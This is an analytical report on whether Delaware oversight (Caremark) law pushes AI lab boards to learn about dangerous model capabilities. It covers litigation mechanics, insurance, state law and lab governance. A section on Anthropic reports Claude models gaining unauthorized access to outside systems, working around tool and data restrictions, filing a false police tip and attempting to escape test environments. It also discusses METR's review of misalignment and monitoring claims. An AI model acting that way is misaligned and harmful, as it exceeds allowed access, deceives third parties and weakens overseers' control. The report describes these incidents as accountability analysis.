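An AI lab director who breaches the duty of oversight will probably never pay damages personally. Delaware judges dismiss most Caremark claims before anyone testifies, most of the rest settle, and insurers pay much of the settlement money. The larger personal burden is likely to be years of litigation over what the board's records contain.

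### From a disaster to a lawsuit

Suppose an attacker uses a lab's model, and the lab pays $2 billion to settle with regulators and victims. A stockholder with a few hundred shares wants the directors to repay the company. The stockholder's lawyers will usually start by requesting a books-and-records inspection under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets stockholders see certain company documents before suing.

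The stockholder must first show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, calls the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that a divided Delaware Supreme Court accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay for this purpose in March 2026. The case involved press reporting, which McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* notes often relies on confidential sources. A news story quoting anonymous members of a lab's safety team might therefore be enough for a stockholder to get access to some of the company's files.

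Once the stockholder sues, the directors will ask the judge to dismiss the case, usually because the stockholder never asked the board to sue. The stockholder must answer with specific facts, and has few ways to find them. In the second Boeing suit, the company had already produced documents for a related federal case. But Zurn made the stockholders rely on what they had obtained under section 220, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* in Today's General Counsel.

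Most claims end at this stage. Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) calculates that about 44% of Caremark claims survived it in the 14 months after the Blue Bell ruling. Over the next two years, only one of 12, the first Boeing suit, did. The numbers are small, and the Weinberg Center suggests that boards may have improved their procedures, which would also make claims harder to bring.

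The average may understate the danger to a lab's directors after a catastrophe. In *2024 Caremark Developments*, Weinstein, Richter and colleagues reviewed four oversight claims that courts dismissed in late 2023 and early 2024. One concerned executives' personal use of a shoe company's planes, and another a scooter maker's accounts. They argue that none of the four had facts bad enough to test the courts' approach, and that a claim could still succeed after an extreme disaster. A mass killing carried out with a lab's model would be such a disaster, though the stockholder would still need evidence of bad faith.

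A claim that survives a motion to dismiss can still end before trial. The board may appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors, often new ones, to investigate the claim and decide whether pursuing it would benefit the company. If the committee recommends dropping the suit, the judge examines its independence, its good faith and the quality of its investigation, and may then separately judge whether dismissal serves the company's interests. Shapira treats how much courts should defer to these committees in oversight cases as an open policy question. A lab that replaced several directors after a disaster could use such a committee to regain control of the lawsuit.

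### Who pays when a case settles?

The Blue Bell suit settled for $60 million in 2020. The Boeing suit settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Romanek's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* describes this as the largest settlement ever in a Delaware oversight case. Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and to have at least three directors with experience in fields such as aviation, engineering or product safety.

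Insurance matters so much because the company receives the money in a derivative suit. Delaware law lets a company pay its directors' legal expenses, but it doesn't let the company reimburse them for a settlement they owe to it. The company can buy them insurance that covers the settlement.

Directors' liability insurance typically excludes deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a court has made a final finding of it. A director who settles avoids that finding and keeps the coverage. Even with strong evidence, the stockholder's lawyers also have a reason to settle, because winning a judgment of bad faith could end the coverage and leave them trying to collect from the directors themselves.

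*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors (those who were not executives) of American public companies had paid from their own pockets. The best known followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which had both collapsed with enormous losses. A lab bankrupted by a catastrophe would fit that pattern better than Boeing does.

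Insurance could also become harder to get. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expected more Caremark claims to put pressure on directors' coverage. If insurers refused to cover losses from dangerous models, a lab's directors would face a much larger financial risk than past settlements suggest.

In the earlier model of the board's choice, fear of liability could make a director ask for a test only if the director would personally lose more than about five times as much from liability as from adding safeguards. Insurance covers most of the financial loss from liability. The director would still lose time, face public embarrassment and perhaps receive fewer invitations to join other boards, which may or may not outweigh the pressure to release a model.

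### One day of testimony at Meta

Delaware came closest to a verdict against a large company's directors in a suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Stockholders sued Facebook's leaders in 2018. They alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations and then agreed to an excessive $5 billion federal fine to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability.

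The trial began on July 16, 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025), the defendants included Zuckerberg and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. The two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. Tom Hals of Reuters reported in November that the defendants would pay Meta $190 million, and that the board had agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers.

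The company recovered $190 million, about 2.4% of the $8 billion the stockholders had once sought. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal in April 2026, with insurers paying at least part of it. The suit also made a separate accusation of disloyalty over the fine, so the $190 million can't be treated as the value of the oversight claim alone.

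The Meta settlement left the law unchanged. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) notes that no stockholder had ever won by arguing that a board completely failed to oversee its company. DLA Piper (2025) observes that a decision might have clarified what directors and officers must do.

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examines every Delaware Caremark decision and concludes that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality". The doctrine has changed how boards behave, but judges rarely hold anyone liable under it. Shiman repeated the argument in September 2026 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, using the Meta trial as an example.

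There is strong evidence that directors are rarely held liable, but court decisions alone don't capture the whole threat. The Blue Bell, Boeing and Meta cases all ended without a judgment against the directors, yet their settlements totaled almost half a billion dollars. Exaggerated fear of liability can also change behavior. Directors have more reason to ask for a test if they overestimate the punishment for ignorance, and more reason to avoid one if they overestimate the punishment for knowing. Shiman's finding doesn't show which mistake is more common.

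### Why silence in the minutes became dangerous

Shapira attributes the revival of Caremark claims partly to courts' greater willingness to let stockholders see internal documents. Before that, stockholders usually had to guess what had happened in the boardroom, and judges would dismiss claims based on those guesses. Stockholders who could read the minutes could show that the board had never discussed a subject.

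When outsiders couldn't see a board's minutes, the board lost little by leaving them blank. Once stockholders could inspect them, minutes that didn't mention a central risk became evidence that the directors had not tried to oversee it, as at Blue Bell. Shapira sees this pressure to document as part of how the information-systems claim discourages deliberate ignorance.

The first Boeing case added to this pressure even though it never reached trial. Shapira argues in *Max Oversight Duties* that the case changed the advice lawyers gave directors, and that heavier and more critical press coverage then damaged reputations. Shapira also worries that the ruling may have weakened corporate law's protections against hindsight.

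A good record can also prevent a suit. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a blog post by Meredith Ervine, points out that the documents a company produces may convince a stockholder's lawyers that they have no case worth filing. After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise advised boards to record their engagement with risks as it happens.

But a lab's board could record that it "discussed biological evaluations" without asking what they found.

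### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed inspection through a law known as SB 21 (unrelated to California's SB 53). The amended section 220 limits most requests to nine kinds of formal records. They include the minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials the board received in connection with actions it took. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes two exceptions:

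- If certain formal records, such as minutes, do not exist, a judge may order the company to produce their "functional equivalent".
- A stockholder can get other specific records by showing a "compelling need" and proving with clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

Emails and text messages normally fall under the second exception, according to Richards, Layton & Finger (2025).

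Courts had only begun to interpret the new rules by late 2026. In the first decision, *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) gave the former chief executive of an events company nearly all the records he wanted. But the company had failed to defend itself, so Wright had to accept the executive's factual allegations. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* explains that, under Wright's definition, a functional equivalent must convey substantially the same information as the missing record and lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions.

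The *Dayforce* decision of August 2026 is a better guide because the company resisted the stockholders' request. Stockholders were investigating the $12.3 billion sale of Dayforce, a payroll software company. The company's account of the sale described board discussions in executive sessions (private parts of a meeting) that had no separate minutes. The stockholders asked for emails and notes to fill the gaps.

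Mitchell refused to order Dayforce to produce other records, because missing minutes did not prove that such records existed or that the stockholders needed them. In the older cases the stockholders cited, courts had allowed access to emails when formal records were thin, but those cases came before the stricter standard. Mitchell did order Dayforce to hand over financial forecasts that its board had reviewed. Both decisions are magistrates' reports, which a judge can review, so the law could still change.

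SB 21 partly weakens Shapira's argument. A stockholder can still get the minutes and show that they never mention weapons tests, but it is now harder to show what management knew at the time. In the Blue Bell case, the board's silence was damaging because the stockholder could compare it with years of bad test results. At a lab, the equivalent evidence might be in staff messages that a stockholder can't obtain before the motion to dismiss.

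The amendment also makes it riskier to put a warning in front of the board than to leave it with staff. A stockholder can get an evaluation report from the directors' papers fairly easily, at least if the board acted on it, but would find it harder to get the same report from a researcher's inbox. If the board took no action, its lawyers could argue that the papers fall outside the list, which would be a perverse result. A board could also discuss the report in an executive session and leave almost no record. After *Dayforce*, a stockholder would struggle to find out what happened in that session.

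### Can lawyers keep the results private?

A lab might have its lawyers commission a test or present its results, hoping that lawyer-client privilege will keep the results from stockholders. Privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself. It doesn't cover every fact a lawyer hears, so the model's measured effect on novices would not become privileged just because a lawyer presented it.

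Stockholders can sometimes see privileged documents as well. In 2014, in a case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business, the Delaware Supreme Court recognized an exception for stockholders who show good cause, which includes being unable to get the information elsewhere.

Redaction can also hurt the directors. In the later suit over Walmart's opioid prescriptions, the company heavily redacted the documents it gave stockholders, and Laster was willing to draw inferences in the stockholders' favor. Directors who black out a discussion can't easily use it to prove that they responded well. Shapira counts privilege among several procedural issues on which Delaware judges took a "liberal" approach in 2023, which made it easier to hold individuals accountable. SB 21 has since allowed companies to redact material unrelated to the stockholder's purpose, but a lab that redacted its board's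 discussion of a dangerous test would still face the problem Walmart had.

### The labs' legal homes

A company's state of incorporation supplies the rules on its directors' duties, wherever it has its offices.

| Developer | Company whose board matters | Legal home |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation's control | Delaware |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, a public benefit corporation | Delaware |
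| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Delaware |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Delaware |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Washington State |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner | Texas |

In Delaware, a stockholder with a single share can bring a Caremark claim, but must have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong and must normally keep it throughout the suit. If another company buys the lab for cash after a disaster, the former stockholders usually lose the right to bring the claim, which passes to the buyer.

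Anyone with a brokerage account can become a stockholder in Alphabet or Meta. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its shares went mainly to its foundation, Microsoft, employees and large investors. These owners may be reluctant to sue a company whose goodwill they need. The foundation has no stockholders of its own, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing its directors.

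Microsoft's directors owe their duties under Washington law. Washington judges often look to Delaware decisions, but the two states' exculpation statutes differ. Washington's doesn't protect directors from liability for intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law, but it lacks Delaware's broader exception for acts not in good faith. A Microsoft director who merely failed to set up oversight might therefore have a better defense than a director of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation.

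Texas offers directors more protection. Since 2025 its law has presumed that the directors of listed companies act in good faith and on an informed basis. A stockholder has to overcome that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A listed company can also set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that stockholders must own before they bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion. Companies with at least 500 stockholders can choose to adopt the same provisions.

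Nevada, where xAI had its legal home before SpaceX acquired it, similarly limits directors' liability to breaches involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

These rules seem likely to weaken the information-systems claim more than the red-flags claim. Directors who approve a release they know to be illegal risk liability in all of these states. Directors who never asked whether a release was legal could argue in Texas or Nevada that they broke no law knowingly and intended no misconduct. A stockholder might answer that consciously ignoring the oversight duty is intentional misconduct, but that is harder to argue than what a stockholder must show in Delaware. Moving to either state could therefore remove much of a board's legal reason to look for dangerous capabilities and still leave it some reason to avoid learning about them.

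Companies' option to reincorporate in another state also puts pressure on Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* (2025) reported that Meta was exploring other states as the oversight trial approached.

### Anthropic's new stockholders

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* headline on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Its directors now face many more potential plaintiffs. The new stockholders generally can't bring derivative suits over decisions the board made before they bought their shares, but they can challenge later ones. Anthropic's charter, like any Delaware company's, cannot exculpate its directors for bad faith.

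Going public has also made it much easier to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Stockholders can sue to enforce this duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $20 million if that is less. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic had targeted, 2% would be $28 billion, while many pension funds can afford a $20 million stake.

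Such a suit would still be difficult to win. The law treats directors as having satisfied the balancing duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. This gives directors a reason to look at test results before a release, because a board that refused to see them would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. But unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith merely by failing to balance properly, so an exculpation clause can protect them from damages. A court order to change course is a more realistic goal for plaintiffs than damages.

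### The money goes to the company

People injured by a lab's model have no direct right to the money a stockholder recovers. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) reports that the settlement goes back to Meta, not directly to individual investors. The Facebook users whose privacy was at issue also get none of it.

Delaware law ties directors' duties to their own company, even when its stockholders would prefer broader duties. In 2024 a Meta stockholder argued that directors should consider how the company's conduct affects diversified investors, who also own shares in many other businesses. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe "firm-specific" duties. Directors of public benefit corporations must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but they owe those people no enforceable duty.

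Suppose an attack causes $50 billion in harm. The lab pays $2 billion in settlements, and a derivative suit later recovers $200 million from the directors' insurers. That is a tenth of the lab's loss but only 0.4% of the harm. If the lab had paid no one, a stockholder suing on its behalf would have had little loss to recover, however many people had died. Shapira writes that courts have not settled how to calculate damages in oversight cases, including when the company profited from breaking the rules. A lab's directors might argue that the dangerous model earned more than the disaster cost the lab.

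Victims could benefit indirectly if the lab went bankrupt. The claim against the directors would then become one of the lab's assets, and a trustee could pursue it to help pay creditors, including victims the lab owed compensation.

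## What do AI lab boards learn about dangerous capabilities now?

Most AI labs have published little about what their directors learn. Their frontier safety frameworks describe tests in some detail, but few explain how the results reach the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have clearer reporting lines than most, but both have still had serious problems getting information to the people who were supposed to receive it.

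### What twelve frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write them. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to the more important criteria. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

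The best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. Only three of the companies had a board-level committee overseeing risk. Four of the twelve show how much the results varied:

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Senior executive responsible for risk | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
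| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

These grades are for documents, so Alphabet's directors may hear much more about Google DeepMind's tests than its framework describes. A company with a good document can also do less than the document describes. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

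The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. But better governance was possible, at least in principle, since a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, compared with the median of 20%.

Some of the grades are out of date because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The new version requires a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that it contains aspirations and soft commitments but no hard ones, and wonders whether Anthropic wanted to avoid violating the new state laws.

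Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than the scaling policy. If SB 53 covers only promises in the compliance document, directors who knowingly let the company break the scaling policy might be letting it break only a voluntary promise, as in the Marriott case.

### Who hears about a bad result, and who can stop a release?

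At OpenAI, staff put test results into a Capabilities Report and describe planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions and demand information.

The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI made commitments to keep the attorneys general of Delaware and California from opposing its restructuring. The committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits.

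The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board. He was not on the company's board but could attend its meetings. In an Associated Press interview soon after the restructuring, he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

This structure could complicate a Caremark claim, because an alarming report that only Kolter had read would not show that the company's directors knew of the danger. The problem is probably small in practice, since most of the foundation's directors also joined the company's board. An order to halt a release would also alert the company's directors to a problem.

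Anthropic gives more of the initial responsibility to two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, both receive test results and safeguards reports, and the officer's duties include approving relevant training and release decisions. They then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees created to protect the company's mission.

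| | OpenAI | Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| **First to receive the reports** | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Makes the normal release decision** | OpenAI's leaders | The same two executives |
| **What directors receive** | Whatever the Safety and Security Committee reviews or requests | The executives' decisions and summaries of evaluations |
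| **Can overrule management** | The Safety and Security Committee or the board | The board |

The trust's power over releases is indirect. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, explains that Anthropic's charter was to let the trust elect three of five directors by 2025 at the latest. A trustee who opposed a release would have to persuade the board or choose different directors, and both are slow ways to stop a release that is only a week away.

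An Anthropic director could learn a lot from the company's risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and its contents list includes sections on the limits of its evidence and on reviewing models before employees use them. But a report that covers several months and many models may arrive after the release decision, too late for a director to influence it. SB 53's quarterly employee reports may also arrive too late.

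### What OpenAI's old board said it was not told

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

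Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the directors, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He described the memo in October 2025, when he testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's suit over the company's turn toward profit. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had believed some of her accounts without checking them with the people involved.

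OpenAI's new board has a different view. A law firm that investigated Altman's firing for the company concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Toner's claim about safety processes is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, but none of this shows that management hid a particular test result. ChatGPT was largely a more convenient way to use technology that OpenAI already sold. The episode is better evidence that the directors depended on Altman for information and had few ways to check what he told them. Much of their other information came from executives who were unhappy with him, which is an unreliable way to find out whether a model is dangerous.

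### What Anthropic did not know

Management can also fail to inform a board because it hasn't noticed a problem. Anthropic had several such failures in 2026.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July, after OpenAI made a disclosure about its own models. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left it connected.

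The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, the independent evaluator. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

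Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, six months before it found the January incident. A rule requiring management to report all such incidents to the board would not have helped, because the company had not yet noticed this one. Under *Caremark* the directors would probably not be liable, since a reporting system need not catch everything. But the incident suggests that a board should ask how much of the testing record anyone has examined, as well as what they found.

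The August risk report contained another late discovery. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and raised its assessment of one chemical and biological risk. Anyone who told a director during those months that the safeguards were fully working would have been sincere but wrong.

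In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious problems found during testing and everyday work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its web tools. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic said the impact was minimal, and it informed the White House and the agencies concerned.

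In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about a homicide to a police website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it could "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

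Anthropic has since made changes that should shorten such delays. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a new classifier blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, and alerts a person. Anthropic also suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. These measures make someone at Anthropic more likely to know about a problem, but the directors still depend on that person's report reaching them.

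Anthropic deserves credit for making these failures public, and its willingness to do so makes deliberate ignorance less convincing as a simple explanation. A lab that looked less carefully or published less would seem safer.

### What outside reviewers saw

Outside reviewers can tell directors when management's conclusions go further than its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR in October. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

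Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

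A board that heard only that the risk was low would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, directors can't rely on that assessment once the company trains a more capable model. They would have a reason to ask for better safeguards before then.

This review was fairly light because it relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. In Stelling and colleagues' study, all twelve companies had scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings.

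METR had more access for its next two reports, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

The public version of Anthropic's risk report was more reassuring than the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of less than two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

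The public statement was arguably accurate, but a director who read only that version would not have learned how close the estimate was, with a difference of only 0.03. A pass/fail result on a weapons test has the same problem.

Readers outside Anthropic still can't check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and tell readers about the removals.

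*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and wants reviewers to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

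METR lacks the power to stop a release, but directors already have that power. They need an honest opinion from a reviewer, so METR's independence matters more to them. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it can give an honest opinion, though a reviewer that depends on management for access may hesitate to give a more negative one.

### Are these boards too strong or too weak?

Learning about a danger is of little use to a board that can't act on it. Critics disagree about whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures give their boards too much power or too little.

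Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the boards may be too powerful and may overreach, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). They object that investors supply the money while other people decide how much profit to give up for safety.

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as an example. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American states' pension funds sold their Unilever investments, and the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then arranged for the sales to continue. Fried and Reiter argue that the board had hurt investors without achieving its aim.

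Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's attempt to remove Altman in the same way. It put the company's funding and staff at risk, and afterwards most of the directors and several prominent safety researchers left. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's investors are better protected, because a large enough majority of them can reportedly remove the guardians. They concede that this "kill switch" could also make the guardians less effective at protecting safety.

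*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues the opposite, that the safeguards are too weak. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for companies' tendency to abandon social commitments under market pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting stockholders' power. But they also gave a stake in future profits to employees and large technology companies, groups they can hardly operate without. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and blames them for OpenAI's reversal in 2023.

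The chapter also questions who would enforce the duties of Anthropic's trustees. According to the company's legal advisers, the company and stockholders with large enough holdings can sue them. Those stockholders might sue a trustee who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue one who allowed a dangerous and profitable release.

Both arguments rely heavily on the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, which fits the second argument better. The directors had the formal power to fire him, but they could not make the decision last once staff and Microsoft opposed it. However, they gave the public almost no evidence for their decision, and employees might react differently to a documented finding that a model helps novices make a pathogen.

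These structures could make a board more or less interested in learning about dangerous capabilities. Directors whom investors can't easily replace have less to fear from a test that delays a release. But if they expect employees or investors to overrule them, a bad result makes them responsible for a danger they may be unable to prevent. In the earlier model, this expectation gives directors more to lose by acting on the test.

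### Why do the labs test at all?

Fear of Caremark claims probably did not prompt labs to begin this testing. OpenAI had outside experts look for dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first scaling policy that September. A nonprofit board that answered to no stockholders then controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic was a private company with a small group of investors. Neither company had much reason to expect stockholders to sue over its board's oversight of AI safety.

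**Regulation** better explains why frameworks spread than why labs started testing. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined published their frameworks after making a commitment to governments. Six other companies made the same commitment but had not published a framework, so that pressure had limits. The European and Californian laws came later, so they can help explain why labs continue to test and why they publish their results. Labs may also have started testing early because they expected regulation or hoped to shape it.

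Delaware law doesn't explain the differences between the frameworks very well either. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 38% for risk governance, slightly more than OpenAI and far more than Google DeepMind or Meta, whose parent companies are both incorporated in Delaware. The comparison is rough, partly because Stelling and Murray's organization, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

Customers have a clear interest in some tests. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computers wants to know whether the agent will break into other people's computers. Customer demand is a weaker explanation for testing weapons capabilities, which mainly threaten people other than the customer.

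**Reputation** has the most direct evidence, at least for 2026. Anthropic searched its old test runs after a competitor disclosed similar incidents, and found another incident while preparing to show transcripts to an outside reviewer. Both searches could have had other motives, such as concern about the victims, but the timing suggests that outside attention mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from labs' internal AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and a lab that refused would have looked worse than the other three.

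**Staff** can press for testing because many safety researchers want to do it and the labs compete to hire them. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and made safety central to their new company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models as practice for requirements that its policy might later impose. This looks more like the work of people who think the question matters than of lawyers preparing a defense. But employees who own stock also gain from a fast release, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

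Labs also learn from these tests how good their models are, which they would want to know even if nobody outside the lab cared about safety. For example, a hard cybersecurity test measures an ability that is both a selling point and a danger.

The oversight duty could still affect whether directors see the results, even if it has little to do with why labs run the tests. A written rule that sends bad results to a board committee is easy to adopt and would help defeat an information-systems claim. Only three of twelve companies had a board-level committee overseeing risk, which suggests that directors were not very worried about such claims. But some boards may have private rules that their frameworks don't mention, and others may have avoided publishing a promise that a plaintiff could later quote.

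## Which rules would make knowing safer than not knowing?

A rule can make knowing safer for directors than not knowing by lowering the cost of testing, raising the penalty for ignorance or reducing the consequences of a bad result. Several proposals help in one of these ways but do harm in another. The best evidence comes from environmental law, because companies that check their own pollution have long complained that the government uses their findings against them.

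### Duties a judge can check

Arlen would give Delaware directors less freedom to choose how they oversee compliance. Directors would have to try in good faith to ensure that the company looks for violations and reports both violations and weaknesses in its controls to the board. They would also have to oversee investigations themselves, because executives may play down an investigation that threatens their own jobs. These duties would apply only where a violation could well kill or seriously injure people, or where heavy regulation shows that society cares a lot about compliance. Directors would still be liable only for bad faith.

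Arlen rejects two simpler rules. If directors had to pay for every violation the company detected, they would spend too much of its money on prevention and would resist looking for violations. If they had to pay whenever they had set up a poor compliance program, judges would have to evaluate how the whole company pays, promotes and disciplines its employees, after a disaster had made the flaws look obvious. A judge can more easily check whether the directors arranged to hear about violations and attended to what they heard.

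Arlen's evidence that the original *Caremark* duty was too weak is better than her evidence that the new duties would work. She cites one study in which only 5% of boards had a compliance committee, and another that found companies committing hundreds of violations that never came to light. Spending on compliance rose sharply between 1996 and 2011, but she points out that tougher criminal enforcement and new federal laws could explain the increase.

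The main objection is that judges would second-guess business decisions. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, argued in *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) that taking risks and managing them are inseparable. On this view, a judge who reviews how a board managed a risk is also reviewing how much risk it chose to take. Bainbridge later called *Caremark* itself a mistake and opposed extending it to environmental and social issues.

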